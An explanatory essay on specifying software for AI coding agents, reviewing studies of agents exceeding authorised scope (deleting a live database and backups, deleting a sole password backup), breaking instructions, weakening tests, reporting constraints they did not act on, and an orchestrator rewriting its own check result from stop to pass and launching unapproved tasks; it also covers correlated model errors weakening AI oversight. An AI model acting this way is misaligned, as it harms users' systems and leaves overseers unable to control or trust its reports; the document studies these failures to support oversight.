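Suppose the agent alters the invoice table in the company's database. The table stores the exact time each invoice was issued, such as 20:15 on 1 April, but the rewritten line 2 selects invoices by date. The agent converts the whole column to plain dates to simplify the search, and the download works. However, another program runs at 18:00 every day and sends the accounting system all invoices issued since its previous run. Without the times, that program treats the 20:15 invoice as issued at 00:00 on 1 April, before that day's run. The 2 April run therefore skips the invoice, and it never reaches the accounts.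 The tests for the download still pass because none of them involves the daily program.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested how often agents do more than they were asked when given harmless requests they could complete without overstepping. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last is an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for the live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, which would have passed a test that checked only whether the junk was gone.

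In a pilot with 76 scenarios, researchers gave each request in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never exceeded the authorised scope when it had this statement, but did in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. For two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% with the statement to 15.8% and 21.1% without it.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a scope statement. Qu and colleagues built the pilot from hand-picked situations and regard its result as an upper bound. In their full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording and the files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The tool around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a tool that tends to ask before continuing. This caution did not reduce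 task completion, as OpenHands completed slightly more tasks across the three models that both tools ran.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a newer experiment with a stronger effect. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each attempted 128 tasks, and 13, 54 and 24 of these, respectively, ended with changes outside the scope. When the researchers added scope statements and repeated the tasks, none ended with such changes, and the share of Codex's tasks that ended exactly as intended rose from 34% to 99%. But the researchers had reference answers for what each task should change, while the product manager has none and may not know that the accounting program reads the invoice table.

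*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, where teams test changes before release. The user meant it to stay there, but the instructions did not enforce this limit, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

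Ji and colleagues also measured what makes such mistakes more likely. They took 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, and worded each request in 32 ways. When the request named one exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. When it used a phrase that fitted several targets, like "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. A careful engineer would check more often before touching a live system, but agents were almost as willing to act when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system (64.0%) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

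This experiment used mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents ran without asking permission for each action. The best models of late 2026 may guess less often. Permission prompts might stop some bad guesses, but people may approve the prompts out of habit. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine.

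### Why a list of prohibitions stays incomplete

A manager who hears about PocketOS might add a negative requirement that limits the agent itself, such as "The agent shall not delete any invoices." This would still allow the agent to convert the column to plain dates, since that deletes no invoices. "The agent shall not change the invoice table" would prohibit the conversion, but not a change to the customer table, which the invoices depend on, or a new database rule that alters invoices later.

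Each prohibition covers a harm that somebody has imagined, but there is no limit to the actions an agent could take, and the same harm can come about in many ways. To list all those ways, a person would need to know every part of the system the agent can reach, including programs that other teams run.

The manager can instead state what the agent may do and rule out everything else:

7. The agent may add files to the download feature's folder and may read the invoice table. It shall change nothing else.

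This line forbids the conversion even if the manager has never heard of the accounting program. But the agent may need something that the manager forgot to allow. In the experiment with scope statements, Qwen Code kept trying to write notes to its own memory files. The permission check blocked these writes, and the agent left tasks unfinished. Only 49% of its tasks ended as intended, compared with 94% for Claude Code.

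A permission can also be too broad. If line 7 allowed "any database changes the feature needs", the agent could argue that the feature needed plain dates. Even researchers who study overstepping have to judge where the boundary lies. The guidelines in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) allow more latitude for a vague request such as "fix the build" than for a precise one like "fix this test". Qu and colleagues could include only scenarios whose boundaries they could list beforehand, so their rates do not cover situations where that was impossible.

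The company can enforce part of line 7 by giving the agent a database account that can read the invoice table but not alter it. The conversion then fails even if the agent ignores the specification.

### Instructions that agents break

A clear and correct specification helps only if the agent follows it. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANCHOR* with 358 tasks from real software projects. Each task had about eight constraints on how to do the work, such as editing only a certain folder or reproducing a bug before fixing it. A language model wrote the constraints, based on the kinds of instructions developers give agents. Five engineers checked the constraints for 50 of the tasks and judged 94% of them feasible.

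The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a tool called Cline, met 70.1% of individual constraints. It completed 43.6% of the tasks but met every checklist requirement in only 19.0%. At least 24.6% of the tasks therefore ended with working code that violated at least one requirement.

The 19.0% is a strict measure because an incomplete report counts against a task as much as a change that breaks other programs. Some tasks also deliberately included conflicting constraints, with a rule for which should take priority, and an agent that correctly gave up the less important one still failed the full checklist. An agent can also meet most individual constraints and still fail most full checklists. If it had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, it would meet all eight only about 6% of the time.

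The table shows how often agents met some of the types of constraint, averaged over seven other models in two tools.

| Type of constraint | Example | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Add no unapproved package | 72.4% |
| Security and dangerous operations | Run no prohibited command | 68.7% |
| Scope of changes | Edit only the named folder | 66.6% |
| Testing | Add a test for the repaired bug | 56.6% |
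| Workflow | Reproduce the bug before fixing it | 50.1% |
| Reporting | List the commands used | 41.0% |

Agents did better with prohibitions and limits. Zhu and colleagues say this is because cautious behaviour is often enough to satisfy such constraints. The top two rows rest on only 49 constraints each, so their order is uncertain. The poor result for reporting matters most for oversight by specification, because people who do not read the code depend on the agent's account of what it did.

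A model also sorted the failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to constraints the agent had not noticed and 21.9% to constraints it had ranked below other goals, but only 5.2% to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses based on written explanations. If they are roughly right, an agent could become much better at programming and still overlook constraints.

Standing instruction files give similar results in everyday projects. Voria and colleagues compared these files with agents' changes and could check 2,053 individual instructions. Agents always followed 54.4% of them, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change to check, so the result had to be "always" or "never". But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still either always or never followed.

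Some of the instructions in the "never" group may be measurement errors. Voria and colleagues used a model to write a small script to check each instruction, but only 67 of the 94 scripts they inspected checked the right thing. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, so an agent could follow the instruction and still fail. Other scripts reported compliance when they had nothing to check. The split between reliable and ignored instructions is therefore better supported than the exact percentages. The researchers also had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that looks for suspicious code), because the finished files do not show whether the agent ran it.

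Agents can also pass a check without doing what its author wanted. An agent could weaken a failing test, or write code that returns the right answer only for the values in the test. A person who reads only the test results would not see the difference. Tests hidden from the agent make such workarounds harder, but few teams seem to rely on them. Nearly all the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed verified code mainly with tests that agents had written.

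An agent's final report can mislead in a similar way. In some *ANCHOR* runs, the agent acknowledged a constraint in its report but had not acted on it. Human reviewers consistently marked these as failures, while the model that judged most of the runs was somewhat more lenient. A manager who asks a second model to confirm that the agent obeyed line 7 should give that model the record of the agent's actions, not just the agent's summary.

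### When the specification and the code stop matching

Code that matches its specification when an agent writes it can stop matching later. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish implementation drift, where the agent departs from the specification while writing the code, from specification decay, where the code changes for good reasons and nobody updates the specification.

They illustrate the difference with a rule for signing users out. Suppose the specification sets a limit of 30 minutes and the code allows 60. If the agent chose 60 on its own, this is implementation drift and the code is wrong. If the team later decided 60 was better and changed only the code, this is specification decay and the document is wrong. In both cases, a test that waits 45 minutes would find the user still signed in.

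To settle the matter, somebody has to know what the team wants now. The project's history may help by showing who changed the limit and when. But Agarwal and colleagues found that agents had drafted most of the archived change records, which described what had changed but not why. Their interviewees mainly described comparing the specification with the code when finishing a change. Some built their own checks for later mismatches, but these were costly and, when agents ran them, unreliable.

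Nobody has measured how common specification decay is in these projects. In the public repositories that the researchers examined, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded version. That fits the complaint that people write specifications and then forget them, but a file can stay accurate without revision, and moving a file hides its earlier versions. Technical detail probably speeds up decay. Most of the specifications described how to build the software as well as what it should do, and three quarters of those named items such as functions, data structures or library versions. Reorganising the code can change these even if users notice no difference.

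An outdated specification can mislead the next agent. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents had instruction files that no longer matched the code. Unless another instruction corrected them, the agents followed the old file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a program may use which others. The projects already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rules were written, usually because of older code, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. The rules often described the design a team wanted rather than the one it had. An agent working on such a project gets instructions that conflict with the code around it.

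The same problem could arise with the invoice table. Six months after release, the support staff want to see when a customer last downloaded an invoice. A colleague asks an agent to store that date in the invoice table, but nobody updates line 7. An automatic comparison then reports that the agent changed the table without permission, just as it would if the agent had made the change on its own initiative. Undoing the change would remove something the support staff asked for, but routinely rewriting line 7 to match the code would permit every future overstep.

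### When the model judges its own work

Comparing the files before and after each step can catch undeclared changes early. Abdo and Brom built this comparison into a workflow for Claude Code and studied the records of nine pieces of work in seven projects. Four produced software, and the others produced books, a research dossier and the paper about the workflow.

A person had to approve the specification, the plan and the task list before work could continue. A main agent, the orchestrator, then gave each task to a separate agent, along with a list of the files that agent could change. After each group of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project folder with its state at the start of the session. If it found a change that no task had declared, it was supposed to record the change and stop.

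Across 247 of these checks, the orchestrator flagged undeclared changes 11 times. Six came from a program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage. The orchestrator had made three itself outside any task, usually because the researchers had asked for them along the way. One came from a command for verifying the work, which had rebuilt some files. Only one came from an agent exceeding its task, when it ran an extra check that left temporary files behind.

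The check stopped the work in four of the 11 cases, including the one with the temporary files. In three others, the orchestrator noted a reason and carried on. In another three, all involving the cloud storage program, the work paused for a different reason, such as a task failing its own test. In the last case, the orchestrator recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry remained, but the work continued.

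The orchestrator also missed or excused changes it should have flagged. Abdo and Brom read through the checks it had recorded as clean and found more undeclared changes, but did not count them. At least three times, the orchestrator had taken a new snapshot of the folder after an undeclared change, so later comparisons treated the change as normal.

Agents did not always stay within what humans had approved either. While working on a book, the orchestrator asked whether to replace a chapter's figures. It took an unclear reply as consent and added four tasks to the list that the researchers had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited them and started them within two minutes, without asking for approval. The researchers later ordered it to reverse the replacement.

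This is a small study of the researchers' own workflow, with no comparison group, so the low number of oversteps cannot show that the file lists prevented any. Claude Code also analysed the records, many of which it had written itself. But the entries that count against the orchestrator are hard to dismiss, because it could easily have left them out.

Abdo and Brom suggest that an ordinary program should run the comparison and enforce the stop, so that the model can't skip the comparison or edit its result. They have not tested this. They point to a related study by Dhruv and colleagues, in which work loops ran past limits that appeared only in the prompt. One loop with a limit of 30 rounds reached 67.

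Such a program would miss the converted column if it compared only the files in the project folder, because the invoice table is in the database. The company would need to compare the table's structure and a sample of its rows before and after the agent's work, using an account the agent cannot access.

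## Can a review of the specification find what is missing?

The manager might have found some of these gaps before any code existed by asking other people to read the specification. Engineering companies call this an inspection. Several people study a document separately, list its faults, and then usually meet to combine their lists. Unlike Bosch's escape rates, experiments can show how much inspectors miss, because the researchers know about many of the faults in advance.

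### What inspectors find

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated an experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies that they and Victor Basili had first run with 48 graduate students. Teams of three inspected two specifications. One described a car's cruise control in 31 pages and had 26 known faults. The other described a system for monitoring water levels in 24 pages and had 42 known faults. Some of the faults were in the original documents, and the researchers accidentally introduced the others when they adapted them.

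Each reader had two hours alone with a document, and each team then had up to two hours to meet. Readers used one of three methods:

- Ad hoc readers received only a list of fault types.
- Checklist readers also received detailed questions taken from industry, such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined.
- Scenario readers each followed a step-by-step procedure for one kind of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

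The table shows the average share of the known faults that a team found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenario | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Across both documents, scenarios raised the average share of known faults found from 21% to 38% for professionals and from 35% to 51% for students. Checklists, the usual method in industry, did not help the students and seem to have made the professionals worse. Even the best professional team found only 55% of the known faults in a document, and the worst found 12%. Each of the professionals' averages comes from only two teams, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

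Porter and Votta do not explain why the professionals found fewer faults than the students. The students may have done better because they were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each document used a tabular notation instead of ordinary prose. The professionals were also reading about products they did not work on, and reviewers who know the product would probably do better, as the engineers at Bosch may have done. On the other hand, if the documents contained faults that the researchers also missed, the true detection rates were lower than the table shows.

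The professionals' meetings added almost nothing, since on average they turned up 5.0% of the known faults for the first time, but the teams failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found. Industrial results vary more. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, describes two studies at AT&T in which meetings supplied about 5% and 33% of the faults that inspectors found. Some developers used their time alone only to get to know the material and left the search for faults until the meeting. In the inspections with usable notes, only 30% of the faults first found at a meeting came out of a visible discussion. Many of the others may have turned up simply because people were looking at the material a second time.

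### Why an absent requirement is harder to see

Missing requirements are generally harder to find than wrong ones, because people recognise things more easily than they recall them. A reader can compare a wrong requirement with what they know, but has to think of a missing one without any text to prompt them. They also can't be sure they have found every omission, though they can tell when they have checked every sentence.

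*The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, gives some evidence that reviewers find contradictions more easily than omissions. The researchers planted 18 faults in a two-page specification for a costume shop's sales and stock system: seven contradictions, four missing functions and seven missing details. Seven teams of final-year students then inspected it. The paper charts how many teams found each numbered fault and lists the faults in an appendix. If the numbering is the same in both, four of the five faults found by the most teams were contradictions. For example, one line required a list of customers active over the last three years, while another required deleting customers' details after two.

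The three faults that no team found were all omissions. The specification omitted online help, the contents of an invoice, and a way to tell seasonal stock from other stock. Since 11 of the 18 faults were omissions, three faults picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five, so this result is at most weak evidence that omissions are harder to find.

Reviewers at Bosch were more likely to miss inconsistencies than any other class of defect, probably because Bosch's documents were much longer than the costume shop's specification. That specification had only 33 numbered lines, so a reader could see both halves of a contradiction almost at once. Shortening a specification therefore makes contradictions easier to find, but it does little to help reviewers find omissions.

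What reviewers find also depends on their instructions. In another experiment by Kantorowitz and colleagues, the instructor did not tell students to look for missing information and functions. The students found only a few such faults, and the researchers discarded the results. A product manager who asks colleagues to "check this specification" may likewise get comments only on the sentences already there.

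Scenarios may work partly because they give readers something definite to look for. In the procedure for missing functions, the reader first identifies, among other things, the precision that the system requires. If the document does not state it, the reader cannot complete that step, which can reveal the omission. But the three scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did, and Porter and Votta strongly suspected that each workplace would need its own scenarios, so someone still has to know what readers should look for.

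Reviewers can also use the faults they find to look for others. Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, note that requirements faults still slip into later phases when inspectors work from lists of fault types. They recommend tracing each fault back to the misunderstanding behind it, because one misunderstanding can cause several faults. Suppose a reviewer of the invoice specification realises that line 6 would stop the building firm from downloading half of its invoices, because whoever wrote it believed that each customer has one account. Searching for other signs of that belief leads the reviewer to line 5, where the software emails a link to "the customer" as if each firm had only one address.

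### How much extra readers help

Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, had nine teams separately inspect the same specification, which contained a known number of planted faults. The document described a railway traffic control system, and each team had three students and six hours. According to Kantorowitz and colleagues, one team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%, which left more than a fifth undetected.

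This is a large improvement, but much smaller than independent misses would give. If each reader or team finds any given fault with probability p, and one team's miss tells us nothing about another's, then n teams together find a share of

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each team has a 35.1% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.649^9, or about 2%. Together, the teams missed 22% of the faults, about eleven times as many as expected.

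This could happen without the teams influencing one another, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of finding each fault in one half of a set and no chance of finding any in the other half. One reader finds 35% of all the faults on average. Adding a second reader raises this only to about 46%, because the second mostly finds faults that the first already found. No number of similar readers will find more than 50%.

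Kantorowitz and colleagues built a model on this idea. They ranked the faults by difficulty and assumed that a team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest one, and that the chance falls steadily to zero as the faults get harder. For final-year students, they estimated that about 20% of faults had no chance of being found. The table compares this model with the case in which teams miss faults independently and the extreme case in which every team misses the same faults.

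| Number of teams | Independent misses | Faults of varying difficulty | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 36% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 58% | 35% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 98% | 71% | 35% |

The actual result for nine teams was 78%, closer to the model's prediction than to the figure for independent misses, though that prediction was slightly too low. The model's ceiling of 80% is a rough estimate. Seven teams found 83% of the planted faults in the costume shop's specification, and other reviewers might find faults that all seven missed.

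Extra time did not help much in these experiments. A class given 40 minutes for the costume shop's specification found about the same share of the faults as a class given 20. Knowledge mattered more. Students near the start of their degree found 20% to 23% of the faults per team, and seven or eight teams together found only about 60%. All the readers were students on the same kind of course, so they probably missed similar things. A reader with different knowledge, such as a bookkeeper or a support worker, could have a good chance of finding a fault that no programmer would notice.

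### Who reads specifications now

Few specifications for coding agents seem to get close to nine inspections. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had published tools for spec-driven development. Usually a person said what they wanted, an agent drafted the specification, and the person reviewed it. Most of the users who hadn't made a tool themselves read only parts of the specifications or had other agents read them. Some had a different model criticize the specification, and others asked a model to find gaps.

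Some of the toolmakers and a few of the users read every specification in full. They typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and team leads reviewed specifications together. Whether people read specifications in full may therefore depend as much on their workplace as on their own diligence.

One participant complained that long specifications written by agents were hard to read, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. A typical Spec Kit specification in public projects has about 1,300 words, which takes about six minutes to read. But the developers at Lucent had two hours per document and still missed most of the known faults, so someone who reads for six minutes is unlikely to find many omissions.

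The researchers also looked for signs of review in SpecMine, their collection of specification files from public projects. They selected 266 active repositories with 36,890 files in total. Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person had ever changed a specification.

Reviewers on GitHub can comment on individual lines of a proposed change. The researchers found 1,731 such comments on specifications, and bots had written 68.5% of them. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies in discussions that another person or a bot had started. People started only 112 discussions, roughly one for every 330 files. In 210 of the repositories, nobody had left a line comment on any specification.

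These numbers measure recorded activity, which is a poor guide to how carefully anybody read the specifications. A colleague who reviews a draft in a meeting leaves no record in the repository. Some projects save specifications directly, skipping the step where GitHub collects comments. The recorded author is whoever saved the file, who may not have written it.

Single authorship is also partly a result of how the tools store files. Most of the files had only one recorded version, so they could hardly have had two authors. OpenSpec, the tool behind 78% of the sample, moves a specification to an archive when the work is complete, which hides its earlier history. But among the 18.5% of files with more than one recorded version, at most about 9% had a second author, so shared authorship seems rare even among revised specifications.

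The interview participants volunteered to talk about spec-driven development, so they are probably more interested in specifications than most developers. Ordinary practice could be less careful than they described. Companies may review specifications more formally than public projects do. Thorough human review was not the norm among the people studied in either source, but neither source is enough to estimate the share of specifications that somebody reads from beginning to end.

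One toolmaker argued that reading selectively is sensible because the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express the intent, while the rest is background for the agent. Most participants who wrote or checked acceptance criteria, or who reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. They may have prevented more defects or only felt more confident, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know which. Reading the important parts helps catch a wrong decision in them, but it helps with an omission only if the text happens to remind the reader of what is missing.

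### Templates and good practices

Templates are meant to supply these reminders. In the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, a full template greatly reduced failures, but it helped much less with constraints that only the customer would know. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) went further in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* by trying to describe what should go under a template's headings.

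Researchers scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 public projects from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities, such as completeness, consistency and freedom from ambiguity. They then drew 40 practices from the best examples of each quality. Several deal directly with gaps, such as marking unresolved decisions, listing the assumptions a requirement depends on, covering exceptional behaviour, and stating what the feature will not do. One project required that queries return "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", which gives both a time limit and the network size it applies to.

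Most of the 15 practitioners Claudino and colleagues interviewed endorsed every practice. Projects with better scores also seemed to need less repair. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (saved changes) in the top third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. Median code complexity was also 15% lower in the top third. But the results for the density of bugs and security flaws were mixed, and the researchers regard all of these associations as ideas for further study.

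Team size is an obvious alternative explanation. The top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three in the bottom third. A larger team may write better specifications because more people need to read them, and it may also test more thoroughly and have more experienced programmers. The bug-fix rate also falls when a team adds more features, even if it makes the same number of fixes. A project with 20 fixes among 100 commits has a rate of 20%. If a larger team made the same 20 fixes but added enough features to bring the total to 170 commits, its rate would be 11.8%. The researchers also identified fixes by the opening words of the commit message, so the rate depends on how each team labels its commits.

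The scoring has a more basic limit for finding omissions, because the raters judged each project from its own documents and had no access to its customers. They could see whether a specification covered exceptional cases, but not whether it covered the cases its customers would meet. The invoice specification could score highly with careful lists of limits, exclusions and errors, and still not mention second accounts.

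Listing assumptions might help reviewers find what is missing. If an agent's draft included the sentence "Each customer has exactly one account", a support worker who read it would probably object. Writing the assumption down turns an omission into a wrong statement, which is easier to notice. This works only if the agent or the manager recognises the assumption and somebody who knows it is wrong reads the list.

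### Asking people to judge examples

TiCoder, a research tool from a team that included Lahiri, has developers judge concrete results instead of general statements (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*). A developer writes a request in ordinary language, and a model generates several candidate programs and some possible tests. TiCoder picks a test that some candidates pass and others fail, and shows it to the developer, who accepts or rejects the test's expected result. The tool then discards the programs inconsistent with the developer's answer and can repeat the process with another test.

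Given a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the tool could ask whether the result should be 1, 2, 3. A developer could answer at once, even without having noticed that the request had two readings. In the researchers' study, 15 developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. This is a large effect for little extra work, but the study was small and the tasks were short programs rather than features of a large system.

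The method handles ambiguity better than omissions because, like the questions that Richter and Papadakis simulated, it depends on differences between the model's own programs. It might have settled whether the manager's original line 2 meant the issue date or the payment date, but only if some programs had used one date and some the other. If every program searched a single account, the tool would never produce a question about the building firm.

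The developer also has to know the right answer. The manager could ask an accountant to settle the question about dates, but might confidently and wrongly confirm that a customer has only one account. The tool would then keep the wrong programs and discard any right ones.

### AI reviewers

A model reviewing the specification can read every line, follow a separate procedure for each kind of fault, and repeat the work whenever the specification changes. It can also compare every pair of requirements, which no human team would do for the two million pairs at Bosch. Models are well suited to finding contradictions and undefined terms because the evidence is in the text.

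A model can also find some omissions, since it has learned what similar software usually needs. A capable model's review of the manager's original five lines might well include questions about whether customers can see one another's invoices, how long the emailed link should work, and what happens if the dates are reversed. These are common questions about websites and require no knowledge of this company.

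Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2024), in *Improving requirements completeness*, tested this kind of knowledge directly. They withheld part of the text of 40 existing specifications and had BERT, an early language model, predict words that might be missing from the rest. Its predictions included relevant terms from the withheld text, but also so many irrelevant ones that the researchers needed a filter. BERT is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which can generate whole questions instead of suggesting words. The experiment's design remains useful because withholding known requirements makes it possible to count what a reviewer misses, as planted faults did for the students.

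Newer reviewers raise false alarms too, as Yang and colleagues found with ambiguity. Each false alarm takes up attention the company hoped to save. If the manager responds by letting the agent answer the reviewer's questions, the agent will fill the gaps with its own guesses. Agarwal and colleagues warn that delegating the review removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do.

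Several of their participants found the drafting conversation itself valuable. The agent asked questions and wrote a draft, which showed them how the agent had understood the request and what they had not yet decided. People get this benefit only if they read the draft.

### When one model writes everything

A reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from the writer's. In spec-driven development, the same model may write the specification, the code and the tests. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one misunderstanding can then spread to all three. Some of their participants insisted that an agent must not review its own implementation.

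Suppose a model misunderstands a certain kind of request one time in ten. If the model read the request separately to write the specification, the code and the tests, and its mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand. Even then, the tests would probably fail unless all three contained the same mistake. But if the code and the tests both follow from one misreading in the specification, all three are wrong one time in ten and the tests pass.

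Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer compares the results or takes a majority vote. The method relies on the assumption that different programs will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

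Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence problem from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Each program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

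As with the planted faults, people who had never spoken to one another had trouble with the same things. The experiment measured only programming mistakes. All 27 students used the same specification, so a requirement missing from it would have been missing from every program, and a majority vote among them would have confirmed the wrong result.

Language models have even more in common than students on similar courses, because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate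 models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and a few of the official answers may be wrong. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from a software specification. But the pattern matches what Richter and Papadakis found with code, where all ten programs from one model often implemented the same wrong interpretation of an unclear task.

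*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies predate the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed.

Starting a new session with the same model removes the earlier conversation, including any wrong conclusion the model reached. This should help with slips and with assumptions that arose while drafting, but it does not change what the model learned in training. A model from another company adds some variety, though probably less than the number of reviewers would suggest.

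### Reviewing the invoice specification

Suppose the manager asks three AI models and five colleagues from the product team to review the invoice specification. The models suggest limits on file size and an expiry date for the emailed link, and a colleague notices the missing rule for reversed dates. But if nobody in the group knows that some customers have two accounts, eight reviewers may be no more likely than one to find that gap. A model might ask whether a customer can have two accounts, because business software often has to handle linked accounts, but the manager doesn't know about them either and would answer no.

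The support staff could have answered correctly, and their sent emails contain the same information. Each email shows what a customer asked for and which invoices the staff attached. The manager could take 20 past requests, work out what the specification would deliver for each, and compare it with what the customer received, without anyone having to remember special rules. If one request in 20 came from a customer with two accounts, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one. A sample of 60 would raise this to about 95%.

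An agent could make the same comparison for every email from the past year. Its assumptions about customers and accounts would matter less here, because the support staff had already decided which invoices to send.

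## Do formal specifications and machine-checked proofs close the gap?

Comparing the invoice specification with a year of emails could reveal requirements that the manager forgot, but it couldn't show that the code will handle next year's requests correctly. A machine-checked proof can show this, within limits. It is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that the program meets its specification on every input, not just the ones tested. This requires a formal specification, written in a mathematical language with exact rules of meaning.

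### What a proof establishes

A formal specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true when it finishes. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition could be that the list is not empty, and the postcondition could be that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. A test might check that the function returns 7 for the list 5, 3, 7, while a proof shows that the postcondition holds for every non-empty list.

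Much of the research on AI-written proofs uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both hand most of the mathematics to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, a person or an AI model supplies the proof, and Lean checks each step.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier works correctly, the compiler preserves the program's meaning, and the operating system, network and hardware behave as the proof assumes. The trusted computing base is everything the proof relies on without checking. It includes the specification, because the proof does not check whether the specification is right.

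In the relation E, S ⊢ R, a proof about the code shows only that the machine behaves as S specifies. Engineers could also write E and R formally and prove that R follows from E and S, but no proof can show that E is true or that R is what people want.

### Measuring a specification

Lahiri argues that specifications are now the bottleneck, because verification tools have nothing to check without them and only the user can confirm that a specification is correct. Writing them also takes a lot of effort. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies this effort as the main limit on the practical use of formal verification.

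Lahiri proposes judging a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects wrong behaviour. A computer can estimate both properties before any code exists, using a set of inputs paired with their correct outputs. The specification is sound on these examples if it accepts every pair. To estimate completeness, the computer changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and measures the share that the specification rejects.

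Lahiri's example is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". It has two postconditions:

- If an element is in the result, it is in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

Every correct answer satisfies both postconditions, so the specification is sound. But an empty result also satisfies them, whatever the two lists contain, because it has no elements that could violate them. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first postcondition fixes this by requiring that an element be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The table shows how the two versions treat some results for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

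| Result | Correct? | Original ("if") | Repaired ("if and only if") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 5 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original rejects two of these four wrong results, for a completeness of 50%, while the repaired version rejects all four. In the evaluation that exposed this fault, automated measures also revealed other errors that human labelling had missed, including two inconsistent specifications caused by copying and pasting.

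The repaired version still accepts the result 3, 2. This is a fault only if the user cares about the order, and analyzing the formula cannot show whether they do. The measures also depend on the examples, so a specification can score perfectly without handling a kind of input that the person supplying the examples forgot.

### A proof for the invoice download

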